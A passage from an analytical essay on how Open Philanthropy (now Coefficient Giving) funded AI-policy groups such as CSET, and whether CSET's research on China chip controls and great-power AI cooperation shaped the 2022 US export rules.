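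Coefficient Giving's spending seems to fit that description. Most of its 2026 AI budget would count as Plan 2. Its documented cooperation grants are tiny by comparison, and most dialogues aim for much less than a halt to the race. But the two plans don't correspond to the division between security and cooperation work. Chip controls, for example, could belong to Plan 1 if they are meant to slow everyone down, or to Plan 2 if they are meant to give a careful developer more time.

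One commenter replied that the plans do conflict, because people who have given up on stopping the race have a reason to speed up their own side. This is a fair objection to an AI company that says it must win the race, but it applies less to a researcher who makes AI systems safer no matter who builds them.

Another forum post, *Are you here to win or the win the race?*, applies the division to organisations. It places the Future of Life Institute among those who favour regulation and are cautiously hopeful about international cooperation, and suggests that Open Philanthropy and IAPS may belong with those who want the United States to beat China. Neither of the latter two fits that group well, since IAPS also works on US–China dialogue and Open Philanthropy has funded several cooperation groups.

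In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Michel Justen groups individuals into "tribes" whose members share beliefs about AI, feel some camaraderie, and use the same events, forums or sources of money. AI safety is one tribe, and the "Tech Right" around Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen is another. Justen doesn't count China hawks as a tribe, because nearly everyone in Washington says they want to beat China, and they use the phrase to argue for opposite policies. Safety advocates and traditional hawks want to deny China chips, whereas the Tech Right wants to sell chips widely so that other countries depend on American technology. Safety advocates have also argued that regulation will help beat China, because people will adopt AI faster if they trust it.

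Justen discloses that Coefficient Giving funds his employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, so he may be inclined to see the funder's allies as more than simple hawks. But these positions are public and anyone can check them, and they explain how critics can reach such different conclusions. A reader who hears a safety advocate promise to beat China may take the advocate for a hawk and miss that the advocate also wants to regulate American companies.

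Some individuals don't fit either. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the American government was determined to lose the AI race in the name of winning it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, called his argument about the race "bizarre" and said that it reflected a common mistake among safety advocates. Mowshowitz sounds like a hawk on chips, but he also thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone will probably die, which would put him close to Camp B.

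### Why Open Philanthropy funded CSET

CSET is the best test of the cold-war charge, because Open Philanthropy published its reasons for funding CSET before the chip controls existed. It wrote in 2019 that officials in national security and foreign policy were "often overly focused on technological superiority". It took this view from *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Having better technology than a rival doesn't prevent accidents with that technology, or what Open Philanthropy called emergent effects, such as an arms race or a crisis in which each side feels it must strike first or lose its weapons.

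Open Philanthropy thought accidents and emergent effects were among the most important risks from advanced AI, and that the single-minded pursuit of superiority could make these risks much worse. It therefore wanted well-informed advisers who took the risks seriously and whom security officials would listen to. It thought Matheny was unusually attentive to the risks of emerging technologies. His founding team included a former Pentagon official who had worked on arms control, and Ben Buchanan, who wrote a book about how the security dilemma applies to hacking.

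Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding a national-security institution were much closer to what Karnofsky calls "caution" than to "competition". Davis's argument doesn't depend on the funders having had hostile motives, but anyone who claims that they created CSET to start a cold war has to explain why they wrote the opposite at the time.

In the same document, Open Philanthropy listed several ways the grant might go wrong: CSET's advice might be premature, it might attract regulation too early, Matheny might leave, or the new organisation might struggle. It didn't mention that CSET could strengthen the preoccupation with superiority it was supposed to correct, or worsen relations with China. Open Philanthropy had said it would reconsider its support if Matheny left. He was already at the White House when it gave CSET its second-largest grant, in August 2021.

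### What CSET published about China

In December 2019, CSET published one paper on how to restrict China's access to chips and another on how to work with China on AI safety.

*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Saif Khan, 2019) concentrated on photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the advanced machines, and American companies supplied other essential tools. Khan thought that if the three countries stopped selling to China, its factories would eventually make 90-nanometre chips at best, whereas the best AI chips were usually made at 16 nanometres or below. He warned that export controls could raise tensions and provoke retaliation. Toolmakers would also lose money. The American company Applied Materials, for example, got 30% of its revenue from China.

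The other paper, Imbrie and Kania's *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, recommended "selective, pragmatic" engagement with China and Russia to correct misperceptions and prevent accidental escalation. It said that talk of an "AI arms race" could make the problem worse. It also acknowledged that a rival might put its AI systems into weapons sooner if it learned to make them more reliable. CSET published a shorter article arguing for such talks between rival militaries as well.

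In *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Khan (2021) asked for tighter multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. He also wanted the United States to look for ways to work with China on AI, to "build confidence and avoid races to the bottom", and cited Imbrie and Kania in support. Davis called this combination paradoxical, but the United States did something similar when it shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union.

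CSET's later work included plenty on competition. CSET researchers reported that China's military relied on American technology for its AI chips, and Emily Weinstein, a CSET fellow, proposed a new export control regime to a congressional commission. After the 2022 export controls took effect, *The Limits of the China Chip Ban*, by two CSET researchers and a co-author (Dohmen, Feldgoise and Kupchan), examined their weaknesses. These examples show that CSET's researchers worked on both competition and cooperation, but not how they divided their time.

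RAND is similar. Besides its research on the race to build general AI, it has published *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which argues that such engagement is especially important because China builds some of the world's most advanced systems. The question in its full title, how to engage "without diffusing technology", would make sense to both a security official and an organiser of dialogues.

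### Did CSET shape the 2022 chip rules?

In January 2021, CSET published Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a detailed plan for export controls. The rules issued in October 2022 shared its aim of holding back Chinese chipmaking but differed from it in important ways.

| | CSET's plan, January 2021 | Biden administration's rules, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Deny China advanced tools | Restrict China's advanced chip production |
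| Advanced AI chips | Allow most peaceful, commercial sales, with targeted controls on military and surveillance uses | Block American companies' sales of high-end AI chips |
| Allies | Act together, and avoid unilateral controls if other countries can supply the goods | Act alone at first |

*How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (War on the Rocks, 2023) called the rules a "risky gamble" because no other country had joined them. CNAS, an Open Philanthropy grantee, republished this criticism of how the administration had acted. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own controls later in 2023, which brought the policy closer to Khan's plan.

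These differences count against the idea that CSET carefully directed the rules. They don't rule out a large influence, because Khan was in government by then and may have changed his mind, or won some arguments and lost others. But more senior people were involved. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) identified Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as an architect of the policy. The basic idea was also older than CSET's work. Khan noted in 2019 that the United States already required licences for advanced photolithography equipment, though officials often granted them.

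CSET probably helped. Its researchers worked out which machines China couldn't replace, and at least one of them then took that knowledge into the National Security Council. Open Philanthropy had hoped for this kind of influence, since one of CSET's original goals was to prepare its staff for important policy jobs. It is much harder to say whether the administration would have adopted similar rules anyway.

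Muehlhauser, who investigated the original CSET grant, doesn't seem to regret the controls either. In a personal comment, he listed them among what was "arguably" concrete progress on the worst risks from AI, along with government AI safety institutes and the EU's code of practice for AI developers. He didn't credit CSET, and he may value the controls for slowing a dangerous technology rather than for helping the United States win. But his comment makes it hard to dismiss the controls as an accident that the funder's staff would have wanted to prevent. Beijing's reaction also didn't depend on why an American foundation had paid for the research.

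### Recipients, projects and effects

Recipients do not divide neatly into hawks and cooperators. CSET, RAND and CNAS have all produced work on cooperation with rivals, and a donor who avoided them because of their names would have missed it. The names are a better guide to an organization's audience than to the content of its work, since security officials are more likely to read a paper from RAND than one from a peace institute.

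The contrast mostly holds for projects. Khan proposes that governments deny China chipmaking tools, while Imbrie and Kania propose that they hold talks, although the same institution published both plans. The main exceptions are dual-purpose grants, such as those for chip hardware.

The contrast may also hold for effects, where CSET looks more hawkish than it does in its founding documents. Its chip research could plausibly have influenced rules that China resented, through Khan's job at the National Security Council. Imbrie and Kania's paper has no comparable link to an agreement with China. That makes Davis's charge more credible than Erwin's, but it doesn't settle whether the rules made a catastrophe more likely. They may have reduced the danger that Open Philanthropy had in mind in 2019 if they gave careful developers more time, or increased it if they mainly convinced Beijing that it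 was in a race.
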